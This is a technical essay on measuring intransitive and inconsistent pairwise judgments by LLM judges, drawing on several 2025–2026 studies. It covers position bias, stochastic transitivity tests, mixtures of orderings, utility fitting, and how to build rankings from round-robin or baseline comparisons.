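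In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to matters of taste. They asked a model, apparently Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two numbers, names or fictional cities it preferred, using 50 wordings of the question and presenting every pair in both orders. After a majority vote over the wordings, the approximate minimum was 17 percent of verdicts for numbers, 9 percent for cities and 7 percent for names.

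Rates for single wordings varied far more. For numbers, "which one would you put first?" gave the lowest rate of intransitive judgments, 0.2 percent, while asking which number the model would "personally fancy" gave a rate of one third. The most consistent wording is probably the least informative about taste, because the model seems to have treated it as a request to sort the numbers by size.

Position bias inflates these figures. If a pair's verdict changes with presentation order, the pair contributes one verdict for each item, and any ranking will contradict one of them. If 40 percent of pairs reverse, any ranking will contradict at least 20 percent of verdicts, even if the other pairs are transitive.

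### Separating reversals from contradictions

The SAGE test suite, introduced in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, makes it possible to remove this effect. It has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question, and may declare ties. One measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts disagree. The other, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change for all of them to fit one ordering, with ties allowed.

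Every pair with conflicting verdicts requires at least one change, so the second measure is at least 15 times the first. Only the excess over that minimum shows contradictions between pairs. SAGE doesn't report this excess, but it can be calculated from the published averages. In the easy set, the six answers come from models of very different ability, while in the hard set all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows five of the 13 judges, which date from 2024 and 2025, and a group of people.

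| Judge | Easy: pairs in conflict | Easy: changes needed | Easy: excess | Hard: pairs in conflict | Hard: changes needed | Hard: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 1.09 | 0.01 | 25.0% | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 2.16 | 0.01 | 43.6% | 6.70 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 2.49 | 0.09 | 46.0% | 7.76 | 0.86 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 4.43 | 0.25 | 46.4% | 7.69 | 0.73 |
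| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 3.41 | 0.10 | 57.3% | 8.87 | 0.27 |
| People | 14.5% | 2.24 | 0.06 | 33.2% | 6.52 | 1.54 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge on both published measures. But nearly all the changes the judges needed came from conflicts within a pair, which account for 6.54 of the 6.70 changes for GPT-5-Chat on the hard set. The second measure therefore adds little to the first for most judges, although its name suggests a separate test of transitivity.

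A small excess doesn't prove that a judge is transitive, because a reversed pair can be ranked in either direction with the same number of changes. If A–B and B–C reverse and C beats A both times, the order C, B, A needs only the two changes that the reversals already require. An evaluator who recorded the reversals as ties would count the same triad as an intransitive tie. If a judge always picked the first answer, its judgments would need 15 changes, but the excess would be zero because the reversals already require all 15.

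The figures for people come from 20 graduate students and 50 questions. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so the figures measure disagreement between people as well as each person's inconsistency. A group of people can therefore contradict itself more than most of these judges do, but the figures don't show how consistent one careful person would be.

The suite also tested a remedy in which the judge wrote its criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair. Conflicts within pairs fell by 16.1 percent and the changes needed by 11.0 percent. This suggests that the judges' criteria had shifted from pair to pair.

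### What happens as items are added

Adding items can change the rate of cycles even if the judge stays the same. Pokharel and colleagues analyse a Bradley–Terry judge whose items have evenly spaced latent scores. Three items spaced one unit apart form a cycle 13 percent of the time, while three spaced five units apart do so about once in 11,000 times. Almost all cycles therefore involve close neighbours. The number of triads of close neighbours grows in proportion to the number of items, while the number of all triads grows with its cube, so doubling a long list at the same spacing cuts the expected rate to about a quarter.

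Pokharel and colleagues then tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They had the models decide which of two homeless households should get housing first, or which of two emergency patients was more urgent. As the number of cases grew, the rate of cycles stayed about the same. They conclude that the models' errors don't depend on the distance between items in the way the Bradley–Terry model requires.

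The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. It varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets from each full collection. A random triad from a random subset is a random triad from the whole collection, so the expected rate doesn't depend on the subset's size, whatever the kind of judge. The theoretical rate falls only because each new item extends the range of scores, whereas new households mostly fall between existing ones and make neighbours closer. Plotting the error rate against the distance between cases would test the model directly.

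The constant rate is still useful because a small random sample is enough to estimate it. Pokharel and colleagues suggest comparing every pair among about 30 items, which takes 435 comparisons. If the evaluator has compared only a random selection of pairs, the triads with all three verdicts give an unbiased estimate, but there may be few of them. When 40 percent of pairs have been compared, only 6.4 percent of triads are complete.

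Kendall's coefficient varies with the number of items even when the rate of intransitive triads is the same, because the maximum possible rate depends on the number of items. If 5 percent of triads are intransitive, the coefficient is 0.90 for five items, 0.82 for 30 and 0.80 for a very long list. Coefficients from lists of different lengths therefore can't be compared directly, but rates per triad can if the items are equally hard to tell apart.

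The coefficient also describes only one run. Llama had the highest coefficient on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings agreed most closely from one run to the next.

### What an average over documents hides

An average can also hide large differences between the texts being judged. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) took 30 news articles from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, with eight summaries of each article. They had four judges from 2024 and 2025 choose the better summary in every pair, then calculated the rate of strict cycles separately for each article's 56 triads.

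The table gives the results for coherence. The last column shows how many articles would have a cycle if each triad independently had the average chance of being cyclic.

| Judge | Average rate | Articles with a cycle | Worst article | Articles expected if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 3.6% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 7.1% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 14.3% | 71% |
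| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 30.4% | 90% |

Mistral's cycle rate averages 4.1 percent, but on one article it is 30.4 percent, or 17 cycles. Coin tosses would produce 14 on average. Half of the articles have no cycles, and this one accounts for about a quarter of Mistral's total. The evaluator should not use Mistral's verdicts on it.

Llama's 13 or 14 cycles were less concentrated, spread over ten articles with at most two in each. With 56 triads per article, even a very low rate of cycles will affect many articles. The number of cycles in the worst article and the full distribution across articles are therefore more informative than the share of affected articles, which Gupta and Kumar present as evidence that inconsistency is widespread. That share reached 67 percent for Llama on fluency.

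Some clustering is also expected, because one wrong verdict between the best and worst of eight summaries creates six cycles. Mistral's 17 cycles could come from as few as five wrong verdicts out of 28. The judges compared each pair three times, so the two orders couldn't be used equally often, and position bias may have contributed.

The rate of cycles varies more with the judge than with the quality being judged. Averaged over the four qualities, it ranges from 1.6 percent for Llama to 3.5 percent for Mistral. Averaged over the judges, it ranges only from 2.1 percent for relevance to 2.9 percent for fluency. Gupta and Kumar conclude instead that the quality matters more, which may hold for their separate analysis of ratings.

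They also ranked the eight systems by reversing as few verdicts as possible. Compared with ranking by share of wins, this moved one pair of systems closer to the human order for one judge and one pair further from it for another, and made no difference for the remaining two.

### What to report

A reader can interpret a consistency figure only with the following information:

1. **The judge and the prompt.** This includes the exact model version, the date, the temperature, and whether the model reasoned first.
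2. **The items.** The report should give the number of items per question and say how they were chosen, since six answers from one model produce far more conflicts than six answers from different models.
3. **The verdicts.** Readers need to know how many calls the judge made in each order, how the evaluator combined them, and what counted as a tie. The shares of pairs that tied and that reversed belong here too.
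4. **Each kind of violation.** Strict cycles, mixed violations and intransitive ties need separate counts, along with the number of triads that had no tie, one tie and two ties.
5. **The spread over questions.** Gupta and Kumar recommend giving the share of documents with a violation and the distribution of rates.
6. **The uncertainty.** Triads from one question share verdicts, so the evaluator should resample whole questions rather than triads. With only 30 articles, a share of 33 percent has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

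Suppose a judge compares six summaries of each of 200 articles, which gives 4,000 triads, and 469 of them (11.7 percent) violate transitivity. A full report might list 23 strict cycles among 2,300 triads without ties, 46 mixed violations among 1,150 triads with one tie, and 400 intransitive ties. The strict cycles are then 1 percent of the triads in which they could occur, compared with 25 percent by chance. The intransitive ties, which come from differences that the judge did not register, make up 85 percent of all violations.

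## Telling noise from lasting inconsistency

A count of intransitive triads doesn't show whether the same triads would violate transitivity if the evaluator asked again. A judge with one stable ordering produces some cycles by chance when the items are close, and these disappear as the evaluator averages over more calls. Other cycles become clearer with more calls, like those of the judge that picks the shorter summary in close pairs. Someone who confuses the two may repeat calls when repetition cannot help, or reject a judge whose answers only needed averaging.

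### Why one pass is not enough

Suppose two judges compare A, B and C. The first follows the Bradley–Terry model and prefers A to B 60 percent of the time, B to C 60 percent and A to C 69 percent. The second has a lasting cycle and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. If each judge compares every pair once, the first produces a cycle 22 percent of the time and the second 33 percent. A single cycle is therefore very weak evidence about which kind of judge produced it.

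With 20 calls per pair, the majority verdicts form a cycle about 3 percent of the time for the first judge and 75 percent for the second. Smaller inconsistencies take more calls to detect. Distinguishing a win rate of 0.60 from one of 0.55 with reasonable confidence takes nearly 800 calls per pair.

Repeating a pairwise judgment, like repeating a confidence rating, helps only at a temperature above zero. If the judge answers without reasoning first, token probabilities give the same information in one call. But if the judge favours whichever option is labelled "A", a thousand calls with the same prompt will make that bias look like a firm preference for the item. The evaluator should therefore also vary the order, labels and wording, and record which version each call used.

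### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

With enough calls, the evaluator can test the win rates themselves. Weak stochastic transitivity, defined earlier, depends only on which item in each pair wins more often. *Strong stochastic transitivity* also depends on the size of the win rates. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, A's win rate over C must be at least the larger of those two rates. Rates of 0.60 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C and 0.55 for A over C pass the weak test because A beats C more than half the time, but they fail the strong test because 0.55 is below 0.60.

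The Bradley–Terry model always passes the strong test. A's lead over C in latent score is the sum of its lead over B and B's lead over C, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger lead means a higher chance of winning. The same holds for any model in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference in latent scores and rises with it. A failure of the strong test too large to be chance therefore rules out all of these models, whatever the shape of the noise. It does not rule out a single ordering, since the rates above still rank A, B and C in that order.

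### Cycles from consistent orderings

The professor who always picked the nearest meeting place produced a lasting cycle from consistent orderings. A judge would do the same if it chose the ordering ABC, BCA or CAB at random for each comparison, with equal chances. A is ahead of B in the first and third orderings, B is ahead of C in the first and second, and C is ahead of A in the second and third. The judge would therefore prefer A to B two thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A, which is the same cycle as the second judge's above.

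In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, known as the voting paradox, for voters with different rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* traces it back to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

A mixture of orderings must also satisfy the triangle inequality from the debate about Tversky's data: P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) is at most 1. Any single ordering that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and every other ordering gives 1 or less. A mixture averages these values, so its result is also at most 1. Equivalently, the three win rates around a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A) add up to at most 2, so if they are equal, each is at most two thirds. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A 80 percent of the time each, the rates add up to 2.4, so switching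 between orderings cannot be the whole explanation.

The table shows how the three tests treat different win rates.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | pass | fail | pass |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | fail | fail | pass |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | pass | fail | fail |
| 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 | fail | fail | fail |

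The last row is the noisy judge that preferred brevity. The third and fourth rows, from *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), show that a judge can pass the weak test and fail the mixture test, or the reverse.

Wasson and colleagues use "random utility model" to mean a mixture of orderings, while *Multiple latent orderings* uses it to mean a single set of scores with independent noise. A judge can therefore fail one paper's random utility test and pass the other's.

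### Bayes factors for choices between gambles

Song and colleagues applied the weak and mixture tests to the Llama models' choices between gambles. They used five sets of five gambles and six formats, which showed the odds as fractions or percentages and the prizes with or without a dollar sign. Each model judged every pair 20 times per format, ten times in each order, and answered with a single token.

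For each combination of model, gambles and format, they calculated Bayes factors comparing each kind of transitivity with a model that allows any win rates. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. They counted values above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity and values below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were below 0.316, ten for the mixture and one for weak transitivity. Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for seven of the 11. Six occurred in the format with percentages and dollar signs, so even a harmless change in how a prompt shows numbers may matter.

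The mixture was the best description in most cases, but this is weak evidence that the models switch between orderings. Song and colleagues note that, for five options, about 12 percent of possible sets of win rates satisfy weak transitivity and 5 percent satisfy the mixture conditions. If all win rates are equally likely in advance, the Bayes factor can reach about 8 for weak transitivity and 20 for the mixture. When the data clearly satisfy both, the mixture gets the higher Bayes factor because its conditions are stricter.

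Guessing also favours the mixture. If a model chose at random, or always chose the first gamble, each option in a pair would win about 10 times out of 20. Win rates of one half are well inside the limits for mixtures, because mixing an ordering equally with its reverse produces them, but they are exactly on the boundary for weak transitivity. By the same calculation, such a model would have a Bayes factor of about 19 for the mixture and 1 for weak transitivity. The untuned Llama models consistently fitted the mixture best, which is what guessing would produce. An evaluator should check that a judge's win rates, averaged over both orders, differ from one half before taking a good result on this test as a sign of stable preferences.

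### Seven models and four tasks

Researchers at the University of Vermont used the strong test on seven open models, the newest from 2026. The study had four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the more populous of two American cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars. The researchers presented every pair in four wordings and both orders, and sampled each version several times.

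The researchers first ranked the items by their average win rate. For each triad, they then measured how far the win rate of the top item over the bottom one fell short of what strong transitivity requires. For example, rates of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55 have a shortfall of 0.05. Some shortfall is inevitable with a limited number of samples, so the researchers estimated how large it would be for a judge with a single ordering. They fitted a curve that gives the chance of winning from the difference between two items' average win rates, then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. They required only that the curve never fall as the difference grows.

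In nearly all cases, the observed shortfall was larger than the simulations could explain. The excess remained when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately, so position bias and changes of wording within the data can't be the only causes. It ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. Both are statistically significant, but the first is far too small to matter to anyone using the rankings.

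The study proposes that each model contains several orderings because it learns from millions of writers with incompatible values and from many people who rated its answers. Its choices would then resemble votes in a "parliament of thoughts". The study fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores and its own chance of picking at random. The table gives the effective number of orderings, which is 2 for two equally weighted orderings and close to 1 if one dominates. The excess is the median over the eight combinations of wording and order.

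| Model | Moral dilemmas: orderings | Moral dilemmas: excess | City populations: orderings | City populations: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 0.078 | 2.99 | 0.017 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 0.026 | 2.18 | 0.017 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 0.086 | 1.00 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 0.033 | 1.00 | 0.011 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 0.092 | 4.86 | 0.063 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 0.030 |
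| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 0.086 | 1.11 | 0.0002 |

The method found three orderings in people's answers to the moral dilemmas. The largest, with 59 percent of the weight, favors protecting children and pregnant women, and the next, with 26 percent, favors protecting doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the largest human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Several orderings are easy to understand in the human data because the answers come from many individuals.

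On factual questions, the orderings look more like confusion about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the nineteenth-largest American city, forty-first in its main ordering and third in two others with a combined weight of 41 percent.

### How strong is the case for several orderings?

The mixture usually predicted pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model did. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. The paper attributes the small gains to those tasks having close to one ordering. But it estimates several orderings for five of the seven models on jokes and four on cities, so the extra orderings often did little to improve predictions.

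The fit found a single ordering in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, yet all eight had an excess shortfall, between 0.011 and 0.077. Something other than a mixture must explain those violations, and it may affect the other 20 combinations too.

One possible explanation is noise that differs from item to item. The strong test assumes equally noisy items, but a model may be much less certain about Denver than about Chicago. Suppose A, B and C have latent scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 3 for A and 0.5 for B and C. Then A beats B 57 percent of the time, B beats C 76 percent, and A beats C 63 percent. These rates fail the strong test by 13 percentage points, although the judge has one ordering and departs from it only by chance. However, unequal noise cannot cause violations of weak transitivity. The study gives an example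 of such a violation, in which GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. This is one triad out of 19,600, so a count of such cases would be more informative.

The labels may also cause lasting inconsistency. According to the published procedure, each pair received two random letters as labels and kept them in every wording, order and repeat. If a model tends to favour "A" over "Q", the result for a pair with those labels shifts in the same direction every time, and no single ordering fits the shifted results. The researchers describe a check for this effect but did not include it in their reported tests. Assigning new labels for every call would remove the problem.

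The model made each comparison in a separate call, so the mixture predicts only a win rate for each of the 1,225 pairs. Any other mechanism that produces the same win rates would fit equally well. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. They say they are describing the models' behaviour, not its mechanism.

### Rankings of moral values

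Wasson and colleagues tested the mixture explanation more directly. They studied whether models weigh moral values against each other, which requires at least that some ordering fit the choices. They used seven principles from moral psychology, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care, and asked models which of two violations was worse. For example, a model might compare a boy laying traps for stray cats with a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse. The vignettes came in six sets of seven, from the most to the least severe, and each set appeared in both orders.

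The researchers queried the five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick) between January and April 2026 with reasoning switched off. They read the probabilities each model assigned to "1" and "2" as the first token instead of sampling answers. The results therefore contain no sampling noise, and any violation would recur if the same prompt were repeated.

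Of the 60 choice sets, 36 (60 percent) satisfied weak transitivity. Only 8 (13 percent) fitted a decisive ordering, in which the preferred option has a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair, and 13 (22 percent) fitted a mixture. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets satisfying weak transitivity, 6 fitting a decisive ordering and 5 fitting a mixture. No set from Gemini or Llama 4 fitted a mixture.

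The figure of 60 percent is far above chance. A set passes only if all 35 of its triads do, and if the preferred option in each pair were random, only about one set in 400 would pass. But position bias may have raised the figure. A judge that always picks the first option can look transitive, and reversing every pair then reverses its ranking. Something close to this happened to Grok in the fourth set, where physical care fell from first place to sixth and the rest of the ranking nearly reversed. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and vignettes, changing the order of presentation changed the ranking or the violations.

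The low figure for mixtures is weaker evidence against the Vermont explanation than it seems. The mixture test is very strict for a model that is nearly certain. Win rates of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 fail it because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 is 1.01, just over the limit of 1, although this judge is consistent in any ordinary sense. In a set that passes the decisive test, the sum can exceed the limit by at most 0.10. Wasson and colleagues report how many sets failed, but not by how much. Position bias can also cause failures, since each set has a fixed order for every pair. Averaging the two orders within each set and reporting the size of the violations would address both problems.

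Averaging over all 12 sets for each model gave a misleadingly tidy result. Four of the five models now passed both the weak and the mixture tests and had nearly the same ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. Gemini passed the mixture test on the averaged data, although it had failed that test in every individual set.

An average of mixtures is always a mixture, so averaging can repair a violation of the triangle inequality but never create one. It can repair or create a violation of weak transitivity. For example, win rates of 0.9 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.9 for A over C give the order A, B, C, while rates of 0.2, 0.9 and 0 for the same pairs give B, C, A. Their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Evaluators should therefore test each wording and set of items separately before pooling them.

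### The case for a single utility

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about consistency. They asked 23 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. They gave each prompt to the model ten times, with the options in both orders.

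The share of triads with a cycle fell as models became more capable and was below 1 percent in the largest. A single utility function also predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted utilities stayed similar when the researchers translated or rephrased the questions, changed the labels, or placed the questions after long passages of code. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that capable models have coherent value systems, not just a collection of unrelated biases.

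The Vermont findings are largely compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, although the Vermont researchers present theirs as a challenge to this view. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles and checked whether the utilities predicted the more frequent choice in each pair. Win rates of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55 satisfy both measures perfectly, but they fail the Vermont test, which uses the size of the win rates. The Vermont test also assumes equal noise, whereas the utility model in the 2025 study gives each outcome its own amount, so failing the test does not rule out that model. The 500 outcomes also differ far more than the 50 jokes do, which should leave fewer close pairs, although the method for choosing pairs favoured close ones.

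The difference affects how the utilities can be used. An ordering is enough to say that a model prefers lower poverty to a kayak. But Mazeika and colleagues also calculate exchange rates, and report that GPT-4o trades about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Exchange rates depend on the distances between utilities, and there is less reason to trust those distances when win rates fail the strong test.

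### Answers that flip with the order

When two options were close, some models in *Utility Engineering* chose "A" in both presentation orders and others chose "B" in both, so the option they preferred changed with the order. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when a forced choice gives them no other way to do so. They average the two orders, which turns the flipped answers into a win rate of one half. As evidence, they report that averaging made the utilities better at predicting other choices across a wide range of models.

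In an example they give, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. But it preferred $10,000 to the car, and the car to $1,000, in both orders. It evidently had a preference when the difference was large enough, so flipped answers in one pair do not show that a model has no preferences.

However, a bonus for one position or label predicts the same answers, as the derivation of position bias as a threshold showed. Under that explanation, the judge slightly prefers the car or the $3,000, but by less than the bonus. Averaging over both orders improves the fit under either explanation.

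Graded versions of an outcome can help show whether a model values two options equally. Suppose GPT-4o's choice between $3,000 and a car flips when the options swap order, so each wins half the time. If it really valued the two equally, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. If its answers still flip at $3,100 and $3,200, these are intransitive ties, because it would surely take $3,100 over $3,000. A win rate of one half then means only that the difference is too small to decide the answer. Averaging the token probabilities over both orders provides a further check. Under a position bonus, the average probability of choosing the money should rise steadily with the sum, even while the answers keep flipping. If the model has no leaning between the options over a range of sums, the average should stay at one half throughout that range.

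The amounts in the published example are too far apart to show whether a model can have a preference even when its answers flip. But Wang, Zhang and Choi got a large gain in accuracy by averaging Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities. This suggests that there is often a preference behind flipped answers, since averaging would have produced no gain if the model were indifferent.

### Does a fitted utility predict anything else?

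A utility fitted to pairwise choices is more credible if it predicts behaviour in other settings. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 percent of the time. This is evidence that the utilities carry over to some extent, but more than a third of the answers remain unexplained. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' reported values did not predict their later moral judgments.

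Another test uses gambles. The fitted utility of a gamble should equal the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the average error shrank in more capable models. But an average error can hide a failure of *continuity*. If a model prefers $10,000 to a car and the car to $1,000, then a gamble between $10,000 and $1,000 should be exactly as good as the car at some probability of winning the $10,000. An evaluator can raise that probability in small steps and check whether the model switches from the car to the gamble exactly once.

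A model might instead refuse every gamble until the chance reaches 100 percent, or treat a 1 percent chance as zero. It could still rank all the outcomes consistently and produce no cycles, but no standard utility function would describe its choices between gambles. Like the test with graded sums of money, testing these choices can reveal a threshold that a count of cycles would miss.

### Comparing the possible causes

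An evaluator who finds a violation can narrow down its cause by changing one thing at a time. The table lists the results expected under each of four causes. These predictions follow from the models described so far, and no published study has tested all of them together.

| Cause | Size of the gaps | More repeats | Swapping the order | Changing the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise around one ordering | Violations occur among close items | They disappear | Win rates stay the same | Win rates stay about the same |
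| A threshold with a fallback cue | Two small gaps and one large gap form a cycle | The cycle becomes clearer | Close pairs reverse if the cue is position, but not if it is length | Telling the judge to ignore the cue changes only close pairs |
| Several criteria | Cycles can include pairs with large differences | The cycle becomes clearer and can exceed two thirds | Win rates stay the same | Naming one criterion removes the cycle |
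| Several orderings | Items far apart in each ordering can still have win rates near one half | Win rates settle between 0 and 1, within the limit for mixtures | Win rates stay the same | Many pairs shift together as the weights change |

Published tests suggest that sampling noise is unlikely to be the only cause of inconsistency. The Vermont study simulated this noise and found larger violations than the simulated noise produced, and Wasson and colleagues avoided the noise by reading probabilities directly. Both studies tested only a few models, and neither shows how much of an ordinary judge's inconsistency would remain after averaging repeated judgments.

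The other causes are harder to separate. A fallback cue such as length is itself a second criterion, as in Tversky's lexicographic semiorders, and differs from other second criteria only in that it matters for close pairs alone. Using several criteria can also look like having several orderings. If a judge stresses accuracy in one call and clarity in the next, each criterion gives its own ordering and the judgments are a mixture of the two. If it instead picks the criterion according to which two texts it sees, the cycle can exceed the limit for mixtures. Separating these cases would require varying the criteria and the gaps between items independently, which none of the four studies did.

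Comparisons made within one call could provide better evidence for several orderings. An evaluator could send the same prompt a few hundred times, each time asking the model to compare A with B and D with E. If the model draws one ordering per call, its answer about A and B should help to predict its answer about D and E, whereas independent noise would leave the two answers uncorrelated. The pairs should have no item in common, because the model might adjust a later answer about B and C to match its earlier answer about A and B. Even then, a correlation could come from a criterion the model happened to adopt for that call, so it would support a mixture of orderings without showing what they represent.

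For an ordinary check, an evaluator can start with the triads that violated transitivity in the first run and a similar number that did not. Each pair in them needs at least 20 new calls in each order, with new labels for every call. The evaluator should exclude the first run's answers, because they were used to select the triads and would make the violating ones look less consistent than they are. If a violating triad becomes transitive, the original violation was probably noise. If a violation persists within each order but disappears when the two orders are averaged, position is the likely cause. For the remaining violations, the evaluator can name a single criterion in the prompt and check whether the cycle persists.

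## Building a ranking from inconsistent judgments and deciding whether it is reliable

An evaluator who finds inconsistent verdicts usually still has to produce a ranking. A common shortcut is to compare every system with one fixed baseline and rank the systems by their win rates against it. AlpacaEval does this with GPT-4-Turbo as the baseline. For 20 systems, including the baseline, this takes 19 pairings instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. However, the ranking can depend on which baseline is chosen.

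### One baseline, several rankings

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 60 percent of comparisons. If A is the baseline, C wins more than half of its comparisons against A and B wins fewer than half, so the ranking is C, A, B. The ranking is A, B, C if B is the baseline and B, C, A if C is, so each system comes first under one of the three baselines.

Intransitive ties cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose the judge with a threshold of 1 has latent scores of 0 for A, 0.7 for B and 1.4 for C. With A as the baseline, C comes first and A and B tie. With B as the baseline, all three tie. With C as the baseline, B and C tie and A comes last. None of these results contradicts the true order, but each loses part of it.

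Xu and colleagues ranked 20 systems 20 times, using each system in turn as the baseline and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20 percent of the systems had the same rank in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on the rank of 61 percent of the systems on average. Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to intransitive judgments, but chance probably contributed. Four of the systems had win rates between 21.4 and 22.6 percent against GPT-4-Turbo, and over 805 questions each rate has a standard error of up to 1.5 percentage points, so these systems can easily change places when the baseline changes. Even when the judge orders the systems consistently on every question, the average win rates can form a cycle if different questions favour different systems.

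A baseline can also be too strong or too weak to tell the other systems apart. If a judge is transitive and always names a winner, a question separates two systems only when one beats the baseline and the other loses to it. A baseline that ranks in the middle separates about half of all pairs, and one that beats everything separates none. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's o3 beat every other system on about 500 of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard-v2.0, a later version of ArenaHard.

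In one study, five judges compared every pair among 22 systems. The study then measured how well each baseline reproduced the full ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was the mid-level Gemma 3 27B, with a correlation of 0.957, or 5 of 231 pairs in the opposite order from the full ranking. The worst was o3, the strongest system, with a correlation of 0.818, or 21 such pairs.

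A middling baseline therefore gives a ranking closer to the judge's full ranking, but the full ranking may still differ from the human ranking. Qwen3 235B was the third-worst baseline for reproducing the full ranking but the second-best for matching human votes. Across all baselines, the average correlation with the human ranking was 0.48.

### Comparing every pair

The alternative is a round-robin tournament, in which every system meets every other:

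1. For each question, show the judge the answers of every pair of systems in both orders, and average the probabilities over the two orders.
2. Add up these averages over all questions, so that a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a win.
3. Find the Bradley–Terry scores that make these wins most likely.
4. Compare each pair's observed win rate with the rate that the scores predict.

In Xu and colleagues' tournament, fractional wins gave a more accurate ranking than rounding each average to a win or a loss, but only by two pairs out of 190.

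The Bradley–Terry fit in step 3 chooses scores so that each system's predicted number of wins equals its observed number. If every pair is compared the same number of times, a higher score means more predicted wins, so the ranking is the same as ranking by total wins. The two rankings can differ only when some pairs are compared more often than others or not compared at all. In a complete tournament, where every pair is compared equally often, the model is mainly useful for the predictions in step 4.

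### How the scores hide a cycle

The Bradley–Terry model gives equal scores to items in a symmetric cycle, as was noted when the model was introduced. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in 80 percent of comparisons each, all three have the same number of wins. A judge that chose at random would produce the same scores, so the ranking alone can't distinguish a strong cycle from complete indifference.

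Step 4 can show whether the Bradley–Terry model fits the data. With 100 comparisons per pair, the log-likelihood is 57.8 higher under the observed rates than under the model's predictions. The usual test statistic is twice this difference, or 115.6. If the model were correct, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time.

An uneven cycle is harder to notice, because the scores give a definite order:

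| Pair | Observed win rate | Predicted win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 67% | +23 points |
| B over C | 70% | 47% | +23 points |
| C over A | 60% | 37% | +23 points |

A's win rates over its two pairings add up to 1.3, C's to 0.9 and B's to 0.8, so the ranking is A, C, B, even though B beats C 70 percent of the time. The three differences between observed and predicted win rates are equal in size because each system's differences must sum to zero. Readers can't see these differences from the scores alone, so the evaluator should publish the largest ones with the scores.

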